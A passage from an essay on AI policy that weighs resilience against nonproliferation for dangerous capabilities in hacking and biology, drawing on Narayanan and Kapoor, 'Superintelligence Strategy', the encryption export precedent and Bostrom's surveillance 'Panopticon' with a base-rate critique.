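Their test for any dual-use technology starts with the offence-defence balance. If the technology mainly helps defenders, it should spread widely. If it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe, governments should limit it. If it helps attackers but the harm would stay local, whether to limit it is debatable. The test is sensible, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's result makes it harder to apply, because the same technology can favour attackers this year and defenders a few years later.

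Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks once a capability is widespread. Like Toner, they think that nonproliferation cannot last, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already common. Nonproliferation also creates a single point of failure. If defence depends on keeping the weights secret, one leak defeats it. If most applications use the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it.

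Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A request to write an email does not show how the sender will use it, so safeguards strict enough to stop phishing would also stop honest marketing. They call refusals "extremely brittle", while *Superintelligence Strategy* calls safeguards "fairly robust" and cites systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them. Both descriptions fit some models, as Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude showed, but even the best safeguards could not determine how an email will be used.

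The journalist Derek Thompson praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) and agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but he asked what would follow if the two were wrong. In a passage they quote, he argues that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. One reason he gives is that even developers do not know in advance what new abilities a model will have.

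Narayanan and Kapoor replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by how far it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They warn that such measures tend to grow, and ask supporters to specify where they would stop. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

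The encryption example is a good warning about governments, but encryption is mostly a tool for defence. The example is therefore more relevant to hacking models, which defenders also need, than to a model that could help someone design a virus. Hendrycks and his co-authors also say where to stop, which is at the weights of AI models with expert-level virology skills. But the world may already have passed that point, since open-weight models have caught up in general ability with o3, which matched leading virologists on a written test.

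Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years, that anyone could download them, and that defenders benefited most. That is true, but the older tools mainly found flaws, while GLM-5.3 also built working attacks on Firefox. The two researchers do not expect an easy transition, and they accept that attackers briefly had an advantage in the early years of the internet, that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

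The two sides agree on much in practice. *Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and mainly gives governments time to become more resilient. Both sides mention screening DNA orders. They disagree mainly about how much harm one successful attack can do and whether anyone can control who has the capability.

Resilience depends partly on learning from attacks. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before companies developed better defences. Society could withstand that damage, but it could not safely learn about engineered pandemics in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, so there are many opportunities to stop it before anyone falls ill. Their claim is about how likely an attack is to succeed, not how much damage it would do, and it is reasonable on present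 evidence. It would become less convincing if AI and automated laboratories removed most of those opportunities.

The evidence about hacking supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts that control is feasible, since open-weight models now match the leading closed ones within a few months. The evidence about biology is more limited, and even a few months' delay is worthwhile if one attack could kill millions. Resilience is also hard to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor blame slow and divided government for the lack of investment in it, and argue that this makes emergency powers over a few AI companies look attractive. DNA screening is among the cheapest and least controversial measures, but the United States still has no general law that requires it.

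### Watching everyone

If one attack could be catastrophic and nobody can keep the means from spreading, the remaining option is preventive policing, which would stop people before they act. Bostrom imagines a version he calls a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output. Bostrom thinks the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

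He says stability would require this, but gives no overall verdict on whether it would be worth the harms. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He lists many dangers himself. Despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might stop saying anything unpopular. Anderljung and Hazell include the use of AI to watch and persecute the Uyghurs in China among their examples of AI misuse, so AI surveillance, which is part of this defence, is already being misused.

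It might also fail to work. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would carry out mass murder if they could. A detector as good as the one in the screening example would miss 80 of them and flag about eight million harmless people, roughly a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but this detector would flag about ten times that many. The officers could clear most of the eight million by looking at the recordings, but they would have no reason to look at the 80 plotters the detector missed. To miss fewer than one plotter, a detector would have to catch about 99.99 per cent of them.

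Every country would also have to take part, because diseases cross borders. Bostrom accepts that this might require a global authority that could overrule a state that valued its citizens' privacy too highly. Such an authority would be a much more serious single point of failure than a leaked model, because if the wrong people took control of it, there might be no other government left to resist them.
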